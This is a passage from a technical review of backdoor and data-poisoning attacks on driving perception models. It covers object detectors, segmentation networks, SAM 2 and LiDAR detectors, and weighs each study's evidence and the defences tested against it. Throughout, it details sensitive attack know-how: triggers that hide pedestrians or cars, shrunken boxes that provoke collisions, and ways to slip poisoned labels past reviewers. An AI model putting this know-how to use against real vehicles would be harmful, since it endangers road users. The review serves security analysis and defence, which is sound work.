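Clothing is a natural trigger for hiding a pedestrian. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* describes about 11,800 annotated frames with T-shirts and hats as triggers. The backdoored detector draws no box around a person who is near a particular, commonly sold T-shirt. The tests cover attackers who supply data, run the training or publish a pretrained model.

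DETOUR, by Liu and colleagues, deals with position and viewing angle together. When they trained DETR detectors with the patch in one position, the ASR averaged only about 4% over 144 positions across the image. Alternating between two positions in training raised the average to between 17% and 47%, depending on which two they used.

The full attack uses photographs of a mug taken from many sides and pasted into COCO images at varying sizes and positions. The attacker is a malicious model provider who controls all of training and poisons 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. The victim receives only the finished model and so can't see these high poisoning rates.

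The ASR, averaged over six attack goals, was 94.2% with the mug in the top left corner and 91.4% over all positions. The ASR of a BadNets-style patch fell from 94.4% to 20.5% between the same two settings. The misclassification figures are generous because, by the definition in the appendix, an image counts as a success if a single object in it takes the attacker's label, even if nine other cars are still labelled correctly.

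DETOUR does not test a real mug in front of a camera, and such a test would be hard to stage on a road because the mug would look too small unless it were very close. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide has a focal length of about 554 pixels, so an object of height $H$ at distance $d$ appears $554\,H/d$ pixels tall. Liu and colleagues mostly tested the mug at 50 pixels. A real mug 10 centimetres tall appears that size at 1.1 metres, but an object 22 metres away would have to be 2 metres tall. Liu and colleagues note that any other object could replace the mug.

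### Arrangements that occur by themselves

The trigger can also be an arrangement of two ordinary objects, as in *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025). The main example is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The trigger is present when the top of the person's annotated box falls between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the umbrella's box extends past the person's on both sides.

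The attack changes only labels, not images, so someone hired to annotate the images could carry it out. In COCO's training set, 1,779 of 118,287 images contain the arrangement, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. In those images, Zhao and colleagues either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 with default settings.

The detectors appear to have learned the combination of objects and not just one of them. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, from coarse to fine. On a coarser grid, the score for "person" dropped only for the person under the umbrella. The drop did not appear on the finest grid, probably because each of its cells covers too little of the image to include both objects.

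Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on nine iPhone videos with 17,100 frames. In six videos, the light ranged from indoor lamps to strong sun, the distance ranged from 1 to 17 metres, and the angle went all the way round the person. ASR averaged 98.8% to 99.7% on these, depending on the detector and the type of attack. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of position, and ASR averaged 95.4% to 98.0%. The backdoor also fired in 0.5% to 3.9% of the frames where the arrangement was absent, and in 11% of such frames for one combination of video and detector. In the video with the most errors, most of the errors occurred when the umbrella was close to the limits set by the rule.

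This is by far the strongest camera evidence for any attack in this group, but it comes from a person moving in front of a stationary camera, not from a car driving towards someone.

The weakness of such a trigger is that any pedestrian with a suitable umbrella can set off the backdoor, so the attacker can't choose the victim and the developer has a good chance of noticing before release. If COCO's 5,000 validation images contain the arrangement as often as the training images do, about 75 of them show it. That is too few to change the average much, and clean mAP fell by less than one point. But a tester who checked people under umbrellas separately would find that the model fails to detect most of them.

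*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses the overlap of two objects, but exploits non-maximum suppression (NMS). The attacker controls training and poisons at most one image for every ten clean ones. For misclassification, the attacker annotates a false box that overlaps the victim object and gives it the class they want. An extra loss term then trains the detector to give the trigger object the highest confidence score, the victim the next highest and the false box the lowest.

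One of their demonstrations makes the detector report a pizza in place of a person when a car overlaps the person in the image. Suppose the detector gives the person a confidence of 0.7 and the hidden pizza box 0.5. With no car in view, NMS keeps the person's box and discards the pizza box, so the output looks normal. If a car with a confidence of 0.9 overlaps the person, NMS keeps the car's box and discards the person's, which leaves nothing to suppress the pizza box. An attacker who only wants the person to vanish needs no false box, because the car's box suppresses the person's.

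This explanation holds only if NMS compares boxes of different classes. Many implementations run NMS separately for each class, so a car's box can't suppress a person's. The supplement to *Phantom* says the attack still works with several other variants of NMS, but gives no success rates for them. It also says the attack fails on detectors without NMS, such as DETR, so YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which also don't use NMS, should resist it too.

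On four YOLO versions from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, the ASR ranged from 78.5% to 89.2% on COCO and from 90.7% to 98.0% on VOC. Every COCO figure is a multiple of 1/65, which suggests that each was measured on only 65 cases. A gap of a few points between two detectors on COCO is therefore weak evidence that one is more vulnerable than the other.

Huo and colleagues also filmed real cars and pedestrians outdoors and showed frames in which the person changed class or disappeared, but did not report a success rate. Hitting a pedestrian who steps out beside a parked car is a common kind of accident, and in this attack that scene is the trigger. But street recordings are full of people next to cars, and a detector that missed or misclassified them would fail an ordinary test on driving data. An attacker would have to choose a rarer pair of objects, then wait for it to appear or arrange it. According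 to the supplement, the attack is also very sensitive to the trigger's size and position.

### A car that seems farther away

An attack can be dangerous even when the detector still finds and correctly labels every object. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector to draw too small a box around a car that carries the trigger. The target is an inexpensive driver-assistance system with a camera but no radar or LiDAR. It estimates the distance to the car ahead from the size of its box, so a smaller box makes the car seem farther away.

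They model the relation between distance $d$ and box height $h$ as

$$d = \frac{k}{h} + c$$

and fit the constants $k$ and $c$ to the KITTI driving dataset. In an ideal camera, $c$ is zero and $k$ is the focal length in pixels times the real height of the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a car 1.5 metres tall, $k$ is 1,050. The attacker shrinks each box so that its height matches a distance 5 metres greater.

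| True distance | True box height | Shrunken height | Apparent distance | IoU of the two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 105 px | 70 px | 15 m | 0.44 |
| 20 m | 52.5 px | 42 px | 25 m | 0.64 |
| 30 m | 35 px | 30 px | 35 m | 0.73 |
| 50 m | 21 px | 19 px | 55 m | 0.83 |

The width shrinks in proportion, so as long as the small box lies inside the true one, their IoU is $\big(d/(d+5)\big)^2$. This exceeds 0.5 when the car is more than about 12 metres away, and 0.7 from about 26 metres. Beyond those distances, a standard accuracy test with the corresponding threshold would count the shrunken boxes as correct detections. At 50 metres the edit reduces the height by only two pixels, too little for an auditor to distinguish from careless annotation.

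Overestimating the distance to an obstacle by 5 metres can cause a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h approaches a stationary one and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 13.8 metres to stop. Its system starts to brake at an estimated 16 metres, which would leave a margin of about 2 metres if the estimate were correct. If the true distance is 11 metres, the car hits the other one at about 22 km/h. The system's estimate of its closing speed doesn't reveal the error, because a constant error cancels out when the system subtracts one distance from the next.

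The attacker only needs to supply images and labels. In the experiments, the trigger was a picture of a Pokéball pasted onto the middle of the car and scaled to 40% of the box height, which on a real car would be a sticker about 60 centimetres tall. Poisoning 4% of the suitable cars (roughly 590 cars, or 1.7% of all annotated objects in the training set) gave an ASR of 96.4% on YOLOv9m. An attack counted as successful if the predicted height was closer to the false height than to the true one. The ASR excludes cars for which no predicted box came close to the shrunken one.

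Shahzad and colleagues report an average distance error of 5.51 metres on cars with the trigger, compared with 1.67 metres for a clean model. The highest errors came from a detector trained with half of the suitable cars poisoned, rather than 4%, but they report an error of at least 5 metres wherever the ASR reached 95%. Larger detectors learned the backdoor from fewer examples. With 1% poisoned, the ASR was 31% for the smallest YOLOv10 and 87% for the medium one. YOLOv10 does not use NMS, so dropping NMS does not protect against this attack. All the triggers were digital, and nobody has shown that a real sticker would work.

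### Missed frames and lost objects

Most of these success rates are for single images or frames, but a vehicle's tracker links detections over time, so it doesn't lose a pedestrian when the detector misses one frame. According to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), a tracker usually adds an object after the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames.

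Suppose the tracker drops an object after five misses in a row. If misses were independent across frames, an attack with an ASR of 90% would cause five straight misses in a given five-frame window with probability $0.9^5$, or 0.59. At 60%, the probability would be $0.6^5$, or 0.08.

An approaching car's camera records many more than five frames, which gives even the weaker attack time to cause five misses in a row. Under the same assumption, the first such run comes after 7 frames on average if the detector misses the pedestrian in 90% of frames, and after 30 frames at 60%. At 30 frames a second, even the weaker attack makes the tracker drop the pedestrian after about a second. The attacks differ more in how long the pedestrian then stays hidden. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to add the pedestrian again, that takes about 24 frames on average at 60%, but over 1,100 frames,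 or 37 seconds, at 90%. The stronger attack therefore hides the pedestrian for the rest of the approach, while under the weaker one the tracker repeatedly drops and re-adds the pedestrian. Requiring more misses before dropping the pedestrian helps a great deal. If the tracker waits for 30 in a row, the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in all of any given 30 frames is only 0.04, even at 90%.

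Real frames are not independent, though. Consecutive frames show the trigger at nearly the same distance and angle and in the same light, so successes and failures come in long runs. Zhao and colleagues' videos run at 60 frames a second, so five frames last 0.08 seconds, and an umbrella hardly moves in that time.

This can make an attack much worse than its average suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' distance test, the flat chessboard worked in 34.7% of frames overall. If frames were independent and all had that success rate, the probability of five successes in a row would be 0.005. But the rate was 83% in one distance zone and zero in the farthest, and the same calculation gives 0.39 for the 83% zone. The danger depends on whether the successful stretch falls where the car still has room to brake. For the chessboard, that stretch was within 5 metres of the camera, which is too close to matter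 at normal speeds.

Tracking also filters out false objects that don't stay in roughly the same place for several frames. It does little against ShrinkBox, because the car appears in every frame and smoothing removes random errors in its distance but not a constant one.

A more useful measure than per-frame ASR would be how often a vehicle approaching an object loses it, or misjudges its distance, before it has to brake. None of the studies of Detector Collapse, AnywhereDoor, DETOUR, CIS-BA, Phantom or ShrinkBox measured braking or collisions. The closest measures are ShrinkBox's distance error and Detector Collapse's delay per image.

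Suitable tests exist in research on adversarial examples. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* reports how often a simulated car ran a stop sign or hit a pedestrian, alongside the attack's success rate against the detector alone, and varies the tracker's two settings. *AD²* (2026) uses a driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A backdoor study that used this score would still have to list collisions separately, because a car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops permanently halfway for a phantom object.

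## Backdoors in semantic segmentation

A segmentation mask assigns a class to every pixel, so an attacker who wants to hide a pedestrian has to relabel the pedestrian's pixels as another class, such as road, but can leave the rest of the mask correct. In object detection, the attacker can delete the pedestrian's bounding box and leave that part of the image unannotated.

Here is the mask of a tiny street scene before and after the edit, with B for building, P for person, C for car and R for road.

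```
True mask             Poisoned mask
B B B B B B B B       B B B B B B B B
B P P B B C C B       B R R B B C C B
R P P R R C C R       R R R R R C C R
R P P R R R R R       R R R R R R R R
R R R R R R R R       R R R R R R R R
```

Only the labels of the person's six pixels change, and the other 34 pixels still train the network to segment the scene properly. Suppose the network gives each of the six a probability of 0.9 for "person" and 0.05 for "road". Each then adds $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.11, to the loss before averaging if the mask is correct, and $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, if it is poisoned. Every one of the person's pixels therefore pushes the network towards "road", whereas a deleted box only adds a few background candidates to the many a detector already has.

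### Counting success in pixels

Studies of these attacks usually define the ASR as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{victim pixels that the network labels as the target class}}{\text{all victim pixels}}$$

If the network labels five of the person's six pixels as road and one as person, the ASR is 83%. It is also 83% if the network labels the sixth pixel as building, even though no pixel is then labeled as person.

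The standard accuracy score is mean IoU (mIoU), which computes IoU over the pixels of each class rather than over boxes, then averages it across classes. Researchers report it for clean images and often also for the non-victim pixels of triggered images, to check that the rest of the scene is still segmented correctly.

Pixel-level ASRs are not comparable with the ASRs of attacks on box detectors, which count objects. A pixel-level ASR of 80% can mean that four out of five pedestrians of equal size vanished, or that every pedestrian kept a fifth of their pixels, in which case a planner might still avoid all of them. Large objects also contribute more to the ASR. If a nearby car fills 20,000 pixels and a distant one 200, erasing only the nearby car gives an ASR of 99%.

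### Relabelling one class

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, first applied the BadNets approach unchanged, giving every poisoned image the same false mask from a random road scene. With a black line as the trigger, three networks reproduced that mask with 97 to 99% of pixels correct. This attack is of little use for hiding one object because it replaces the mask for the whole image.

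They then introduced object-level relabelling, which they describe with a matrix that has a row and a column for each class. Each row contains a single 1, in the column of the class its pixels will receive. In a clean dataset, the 1s lie on the diagonal. Moving the 1 in the "person" row to the "road" column produces the poisoned mask above. Li and colleagues relabelled "person" pixels as "palm" in one version and all pixels as "wall" in another.

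The experiments used ADE20K, a dataset of general scenes, and did not include Cityscapes or any other driving dataset. The attacker can edit the training data but cannot change the model or the training process. The person-to-palm attack poisoned nearly 20% of the training images. One trigger was a black line 8 pixels wide. The other was the presence of a wall, which required changing only the masks of images that showed both a wall and a person, not the images themselves. Values in the table are percentages.

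| Network | Clean mIoU, honest training | Clean mIoU, line | ASR, line | Clean mIoU, wall | ASR, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 77.9 | 35.2 | 71.9 |
| DenseASPP | 37.3 | 37.3 | 83.2 | 36.8 | 76.1 |
| DANet | 38.3 | 39.2 | 81.9 | 37.7 | 75.8 |

Networks trained without poisoned data had an ASR of zero. The backdoored networks lost only 0.1 to 0.6 points of mean IoU on clean test images, but for the wall trigger this is weak evidence that the backdoor does little harm on those images. Ordinary test photographs can set it off, as with CIS-BA's umbrella, and the mean can hide the damage. ADE20K's benchmark has 150 classes, so if the IoU for "person" fell from 75 to zero, the mean would drop by only half a point.

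### A trigger on one object, an effect on another

The Influencer Backdoor Attack places a trigger on one object to change the predicted class of others. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) put a picture of Hello Kitty on a wall or the road, and the network labelled the cars in the scene as road. This suits a roadside attacker, who can rarely put a sticker on the cars they want mislabelled.

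The attack works because segmentation networks use context. A grey patch is easier to recognise as a car when there is road beneath it, so the networks gather information from a wide area around each pixel. DeepLabV3 does this with filters whose inputs are spaced apart. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *ConSeg*, a later attack that also exploits context, describe such a filter in essentially this form:

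$$y[i] = \sum_k x[i + r\,k]\; w[k]$$

Here $x$ is the feature map, $w$ the filter's weights and $r$ the spacing. A filter with three weights per side spans 3 positions per side at a spacing of 1, and 25 at a spacing of 12. If each position represents 8 image pixels, 25 positions span 200 pixels. A picture on a wall can therefore influence the features that determine the class of a car elsewhere in the image, and the poisoned masks train the network to use that influence.

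Lan and colleagues used Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes, and scaled its 2,975 training images to 1,024 by 512 pixels. The attacker supplies data but does not control training. In the basic attack, the trigger measures 55 by 55 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, and appears at a random place on an object other than a car.

Two changes strengthen the attack. Nearest Neighbor Injection places the trigger as close as possible to a car in the training images, so the network learns the connection more easily. Pixel Random Labeling keeps the trigger's random position but also gives 50,000 other pixels in each poisoned mask a random class from the same image. The network can't predict these labels from a pixel's own appearance, and its best guess depends on which classes occur anywhere in the image. Training therefore favors using information from the whole scene, including a distant trigger.

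The table shows DeepLabV3's ASR in per cent, by the distance in pixels between the picture and the nearest car at test time.

| Poisoning rate | Basic, 0–60 | Basic, 120–150 | Nearest Neighbor, 0–60 | Nearest Neighbor, 120–150 | Random Labeling, 0–60 | Random Labeling, 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7 | 24.0 | 54.9 | 9.4 | 66.9 | 65.2 |
| 5% | 62.1 | 54.7 | 82.5 | 45.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
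| 15% | 82.3 | 73.5 | 94.6 | 72.1 | 96.1 | 94.3 |

A network trained with the trigger picture nearby learns to depend on its being close, so this version does worse than the basic attack at long range. Adding random labels doesn't help there. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the combination reached 94.2% at short range and 46.3% at long range.

In the main DeepLabV3 tests, clean mIoU was 73.6 without poisoning and stayed at or above 72.4 with it. With 15% of the images poisoned, the basic attack made the model label 74.8% of "person" pixels as road, compared with 82.3% for cars and 64.0% for riders. Clean mIoU in the pedestrian test was 72.2.

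Some of these numbers look odd. In all 18 combinations of the three methods with six poisoning rates, DeepLabV3's mIoU on triggered images is exactly 2.00 points below its clean mIoU. In the appendix, the results by distance for two other networks at 1% poisoning match, to two decimal places, DeepLabV3's results multiplied by a constant. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern, so these rows add nothing to the evidence on distance. However, another group later reran the attack on a different driving dataset and reached an ASR of 83.1%, which supports the claim that the attack works.

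Lan and colleagues also tested a physical trigger. They printed the picture on a sheet 84 centimetres square, put it on roads, trees and posts, and extracted 265 video frames. The ASR was 60.2% for the basic attack, 63.5% with Nearest Neighbor Injection and 64.3% with Pixel Random Labeling. Pixel Random Labeling added only 4 points outdoors, compared with 23 in the digital test at the same 10% poisoning rate. The picture had a fixed pixel size in training, but a printed sheet looks smaller from farther away. In an image 1,024 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, the sheet would be 55 pixels wide at about 14 metres and 37 at 20 metres.

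The outdoor figures are also rougher than the digital ones. The reference labels came from a network trained without the backdoor, not from human annotators. Lan and colleagues filmed each scene with and without the sheet, and in their example the reference mask comes from the shot without it. If the camera moved slightly between the shots, some real road would count as an erased car.

### Six ways to corrupt a mask

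Most early attacks turned an object into background. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also tested the other directions and two ways to make the backdoor more selective. The attacker supplies poisoned images and masks without knowing the victim's model, and uses a surrogate model to choose the trigger's appearance and the pair of classes. The surrogate's features show which classes it already represents similarly, such as cars and road. Less has to change to turn one of these classes into the other.

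The experiments used BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images annotated for segmentation. Cityscapes results are given only for models trained on clean data. The main results are for models trained with 20% of the images poisoned. The table gives the ASR (%) and the change in clean mIoU (points) for ConvNeXt-T and the older PSPNet.

| Attack | Example tested | ASR, ConvNeXt-T | Clean mIoU, ConvNeXt-T | ASR, PSPNet | Clean mIoU, PSPNet |
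|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | Car to person | 93.5 | −0.6 | 90.9 | −8.4 |
| Object to background | Car to road | 94.3 | −0.1 | 93.3 | −1.0 |
| Background to object | Road to car | 98.4 | −0.6 | 97.8 | −9.1 |
| Background to background | Sidewalk to road | 93.2 | −0.4 | 93.2 | −9.8 |
| Instance-level | Only the marked car to road | 90.8 | +1.4 | – | – |
| Conditional | Marked car to road, only if red | 92.0 | +0.2 | – | – |

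On PSPNet, three of the four attacks lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points, while DeepLabV3 lost between 2 and 3 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve clean accuracy, which holds for ConvNeXt-T but not for PSPNet. For the conditional attack, they report no success rate for marked cars of other colours, so we can't tell how far the backdoor depends on the car being red.

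The car-to-road attack still reached an ASR of 87.9% at a 5% poisoning rate, and raising the rate from 20% to 50% brought no further gain. The choice of victim class affected the ASR far more. With road as the target, the ASR was 94.3% for cars, 75.0% for people, 40.5% for riders and 1.4% for trains. Lan and colleagues found almost the same figure for people on Cityscapes. Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure on trains to their rarity in the dataset. BadDet had similar difficulty hiding sheep.

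When the attack aimed to hide a car, the ASR fell from 94.3% with the trigger at the centre of the car to 70.1% with it somewhere outside the car. This effect of position may help explain why studies disagree about how easy it is to attack transformers, networks that compare all parts of an image with each other. Lan and colleagues found a transformer easier to attack than DeepLabV3, with an ASR of 82% against 62% for the basic attack at 5% poisoning, and attributed this to its use of global context. Zhang and colleagues found two transformers slightly harder to attack than ConvNeXt-T, and suggest that global attention weakens the signal of a small trigger. Global context should help the attack more when the trigger is far from the victim than when it is on the victim, but neither group tested this directly.

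The older attacks did worse when Zhang and colleagues reran them. The black-line attack reached 18.2%, far below the results on ADE20K. Lan and colleagues had also found it weak on street scenes, with 35.4% on Cityscapes at a poisoning rate of 5%. Zhang and colleagues did not test a physical trigger. Their mark is half-transparent and an eighth as wide as the car, which would be about 22 centimetres on a real car.

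### Repairing the network or its output

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences from image classification. Fine-tuning on clean images helped the most. It cut the ASR of the car-to-road attack from 94.3% to 52.9% when the clean images amounted to 10% of the data, but only to 90.5% when they amounted to 1%. Pruning, which removes the parts of a network that clean images activate least, barely changed the ASR. A method that looks for suspicious samples during training left the ASR of the car-to-road attack at 77.5% and lowered clean accuracy. Lan and colleagues had found that fine-tuning had larger effects on some versions of their attack. With 10% clean data, it reduced the ASR of the basic version from 93.0% to 7.7%, but the version using Nearest Neighbor Injection still reached 55.1%.

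The remaining three defences try to detect triggered images, but they mostly did little better than chance. They were designed for networks that give one answer per image, so Zhang and colleagues adapted them by computing a single score for each image. An attack that changes one car barely affects that score. The best result was against the sidewalk-to-road attack, which changes a large area, but the defence still detected only 55% of the triggered images.

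In *RePAIR*, Brosch and Maag (2026) try to correct the affected pixels instead. They treat the attack as a shift of probability $\xi$ from the victim class to the target class. If a pixel would normally get 0.7 for "car" and 0.2 for "road", any shift above 0.25 makes "road" more likely than "car". They found that a network's internal features often still resemble a car when its final layer outputs "road". RePAIR looks for pixels with this mismatch and moves their output back towards "car", without retraining the network or needing clean labelled images.

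RePAIR scores every ordered pair of classes, so the defender doesn't have to know which ones the attacker chose. Cityscapes, with 19 classes, has 342 such pairs. Li and colleagues had expected the number of pairs to protect their attack, since older defences would have to reconstruct a possible trigger for each. Brosch and Maag report that RePAIR substantially reduces attack success with little change on clean images. The method can't repair a pixel once the internal evidence for the car is gone, so removing that evidence is an obvious goal for an attacker who controls training.

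### Would a reviewer notice the masks?

None of these studies had human annotators look for poisoned masks. Zhang and colleagues report measures of stealth, but these compare only the clean and triggered images, not their masks. A trigger can be almost invisible in the image even when the mask labels an entire car as road.

Segmentation is in one respect harder to poison discreetly than box detection. A car-shaped area labelled as road is harder to pass off as an oversight than a missing box, particularly when the mask is laid over the image. In the small example above, the poisoned mask shows road running up the front of a building. Abbasi and colleagues argue that this clash with context also makes the attack harder for a network to learn, so they scatter some pixels of classes that often occur near road across the relabelled car. They use a real object such as a motorcycle as the trigger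 and label it correctly, which they say helps the poisoned data pass manual inspection. That is plausible for the trigger, but an inspector could still notice the wrongly labelled car.

Pixel Random Labeling leaves even clearer traces. The 50,000 random pixels make up 9.5% of each poisoned mask and would look like coloured noise over the trees and buildings. But the attacker needs to poison fewer masks. Poisoning 5% of Cityscapes (149 masks) this way gave about the same ASR as the basic attack did with 20% (595 masks).

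A reviewer who opens 50 random masks has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned mask if the poisoning rate is 5%, and a 39% chance if it is 1%. Recognising it probably depends on the classes and the size of the object. A large car labelled as road should stand out, but a distant pedestrian may cover only a few dozen pixels. Sidewalk labelled as road could easily pass for an honest mistake at the kerb, and both groups changed more than 93% of sidewalk pixels to road.

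### Promptable models and LiDAR

A user of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) or its successor SAM 2 marks an object with a point or a box, and the model returns the object's outline without assigning it a class. An attacker can therefore only corrupt the outline, for example by making it empty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) lists one backdoor attack on SAM, called BadSAM.

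Two later studies of SAM 2 differ on how easy such an attack is. Zhang, Tian and colleagues report ASRs of about 91% for distorting, erasing and inventing outlines in photographs of chemistry experiments, but they give no clean accuracy for the attacked models. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 5% of the training data for video segmentation in the usual way had almost no effect. On the DAVIS dataset, a BadNets-style patch erased the object in 3.5% of frames when the user marked it with a point, compared with 2.1% for a clean model. The patch never erased the object when the user drew a box.

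One proposed explanation is that the prompt already tells the model where the object is. During ordinary poisoned training, clean and triggered frames mostly changed the image encoder in similar directions, so the encoder never learned a separate response to the patch. An attacker who controls the training can get around this by first training the encoder to give triggered frames features very different from those of clean frames, then training the rest of the model to turn those features into an empty outline. This raised the ASR to 93.0% with point prompts and 92.2% with box prompts, but the ASR reached only 48.3% when the user supplied a full outline of the object in the first frame.

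The attack noticeably reduced accuracy. With point prompts, clean mIoU fell from 64.2 to 55.6, although ordinary poisoning lowered it just as much. The two studies differ in their images, triggers and definitions of success, so it remains unclear whether poisoned data alone is enough to attack SAM 2. Neither study tested driving scenes. Because the two-stage attack alters the internal features as well as the output, it might also defeat a repair method like RePAIR, but nobody appears to have tested this.

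There seems to be no published backdoor study of LiDAR segmentation, which assigns a class to each point in the cloud. The point-cloud backdoors listed in Kim and Kaur's survey target classifiers and object detectors. Relabeling a car's points as road would be as easy as relabeling its pixels in an image, but the attacker would need a trigger that a laser scanner can detect.

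## Hiding a car from LiDAR with an object on its roof

A sticker can serve as a camera trigger because it changes the colour of the pixels it covers. A LiDAR records a point wherever a surface reflects one of its pulses, so a flat sticker leaves the points where they were and changes at most their intensity. An attacker could move those points only by reshaping the object, and could delete them only by stopping the light from returning. Kim and Kaur explain that a LiDAR treats a missing return as empty space. Adding points is much easier, because almost any solid object in view of the sensor produces them. The object also removes some points by blocking pulses that would have hit something behind it.

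The number of added points depends on the object's size and distance. Suppose a LiDAR's pulses are 0.4 degrees apart vertically and 0.2 degrees apart horizontally. A ball with a radius of 0.4 metres then returns about 206 points at 10 metres and 23 at 30 metres. A ball half as wide returns about 52 and 6 points at those distances. A small trigger can therefore return only a few points when the approaching car is still far enough away to brake in time.

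### Backdoors in point-cloud classifiers

Researchers first added points to fool classifiers, which take the points of a single object and output its class. *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2021) inserted a small cluster of points near the object and used a surrogate model to choose its position. With 15 poisoned samples among more than 8,800 clean ones, every attack tried had an ASR of at least 87%, including one that made classifiers mistake a chair for a toilet. *PointBA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used either a small ball or a slight rotation of the object as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the poisoned samples had false labels and about half the time when they had correct ones.

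Ordinary data preparation can undo such triggers. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2022) used a 10-degree rotation as the trigger. The ASR was 97.5% when training also rotated the clean objects at random by up to 10 degrees, but 11.7% when it rotated them by up to 20. Gao and colleagues add that a filter for stray points easily removes an added ball. But Xiang and colleagues had already tested such a filter, and the ASR on PointNet, one of their three classifiers, stayed at or above 81% when the cluster was about as dense as the object beside it. Gao and colleagues instead propose a smooth local warping of the object's shape as the trigger, which survives both kinds of processing in most cases. Warping a real car this way seems impractical.

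All three studies gave the classifier an object already separated from its surroundings, so it never had to find a car in a street. Even Xiang and colleagues, who used KITTI's street recordings, cut out each object along its annotated box, discarded those with fewer than 256 points and sorted the rest into "human" and "vehicle". No one in these studies scanned a real trigger object with a LiDAR.

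### Choosing a place on the roof

Zhang and colleagues closed both gaps in 2022 with the first backdoor attack on LiDAR object detection. In this disappearance attack, someone puts a chosen object on a car's roof, and a vehicle with the poisoned model fails to detect that car and may drive into it. Zhang and colleagues suggest insurance fraud and sabotage of a competitor as motives. The attacker contributes annotated recordings to the training set and knows the architecture of the victim's detector, but can't see the other contributors' data or influence the training.

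The trigger is a common object, such as an exercise ball. To poison a recording, the attacker simulates how a LiDAR would scan the object, tracing each laser beam and placing a point where it would hit the surface. The simulation accounts for the viewing angle because the victim may approach from different directions. The attacker then adds these points to the recording's point cloud, on the roof of a car. The roof is close enough for the model to associate the trigger with the car, and other objects seldom block the sensor's view of it.

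A detector recognises a car largely by its geometry, so the same ball can have a large effect in one spot and hardly any in another. The attacker trains a surrogate with the victim's architecture on clean data and searches for the roof position $c$ that maximises

$$\sum_{x} \big\lVert f(x_c) - f(x) \big\rVert$$

Here $f(x)$ is the surrogate's averaged features for the area around the car in scene $x$, and $x_c$ is the same scene with the trigger at position $c$. For example, if a car has just two features with values (2, 1), and the ball changes them to (2.1, 1.2) in one spot and (3.5, 0) in another, the distances from (2, 1) are 0.22 and 1.80, so the search ranks the second spot higher. The search adds up these distances over many scenes to find a single position that works for different cars and surroundings.

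The search follows the slope of this sum, but there is usually no slope to follow with detectors such as PIXOR, the main one in the study. PIXOR divides space into cells and records whether each contains a point, and moving the ball by a millimetre usually changes none of the cells. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no values with a smooth approximation during the search.

Finally, the attacker deletes the bounding box of every car that carries the trigger, so those cars count as background during training, as in BadDet. In the experiments, two-thirds of the cars in each poisoned frame carried the trigger. If all frames contain about the same number of cars, a poisoning rate of 14% means that about 9% of all cars in the training set have a trigger and no box. The clean part of the training set had 3,187 frames, so an attacker would have to contribute about 520 poisoned frames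 to reach 14%.

### Fake cars that need no box

A car without a box is easy to notice in the annotated point cloud. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a second version of the attack that leaves the real cars and their boxes unchanged. It adds clusters of points that the model would take for cars but a person would not, puts the trigger on them and gives them no boxes.

To make such a cluster, the attacker starts with the points of a real car and shifts them to minimise

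$$\big\lVert f(x_{\text{fake}}) - f(x) \big\rVert \;-\; \lambda\, d(\text{fake}, \text{real})$$

The first term keeps the surrogate's features close to those of the real car. The second rewards a different appearance, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. To measure the difference in appearance, Zhang and colleagues divide the space around each cluster into small cells and list a 1 for each cell that contains points and a 0 for each empty one. They then take the Euclidean distance between the two lists, which is 3 if the lists differ in nine cells. The attacker then finds a part of the scene with about the same point density as the surrogate and replaces the points there with the surrogate.

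The training data contains fake clusters that have car-like features and a trigger but no box. The model can reduce its loss by lowering its confidence when car-like features appear with the trigger, and this carries over to real cars. None of the annotations is strictly false, because every real car keeps its box and the fake clusters are not cars. This version is arguably closer to a clean-label attack than to the basic version, although *Mirage* classes the whole study as dirty-label.

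Zhang and colleagues tested the disguise on 50 people recruited online. The participants marked the vehicles they saw in 50 frames containing 213 fake cars, with ten people viewing each frame. They identified the fake cars as vehicles in only 13.5% of the observations. This is good evidence that the clusters don't look like cars, but a reviewer checking for tampering might still notice an odd cluster. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many real cars the participants recognised, so the figure may be low partly because some people had trouble reading point clouds.

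Software might be better than people at spotting the poisoned frames. In the main test, the attack placed three copies of each fake car in the same frame. A real scanner would not record the same arrangement of points in three places, so a search for repeated clusters could expose the poisoned frames. Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and an attacker could evade the search by varying the copies, though that would take more computation.

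### Results on recorded data

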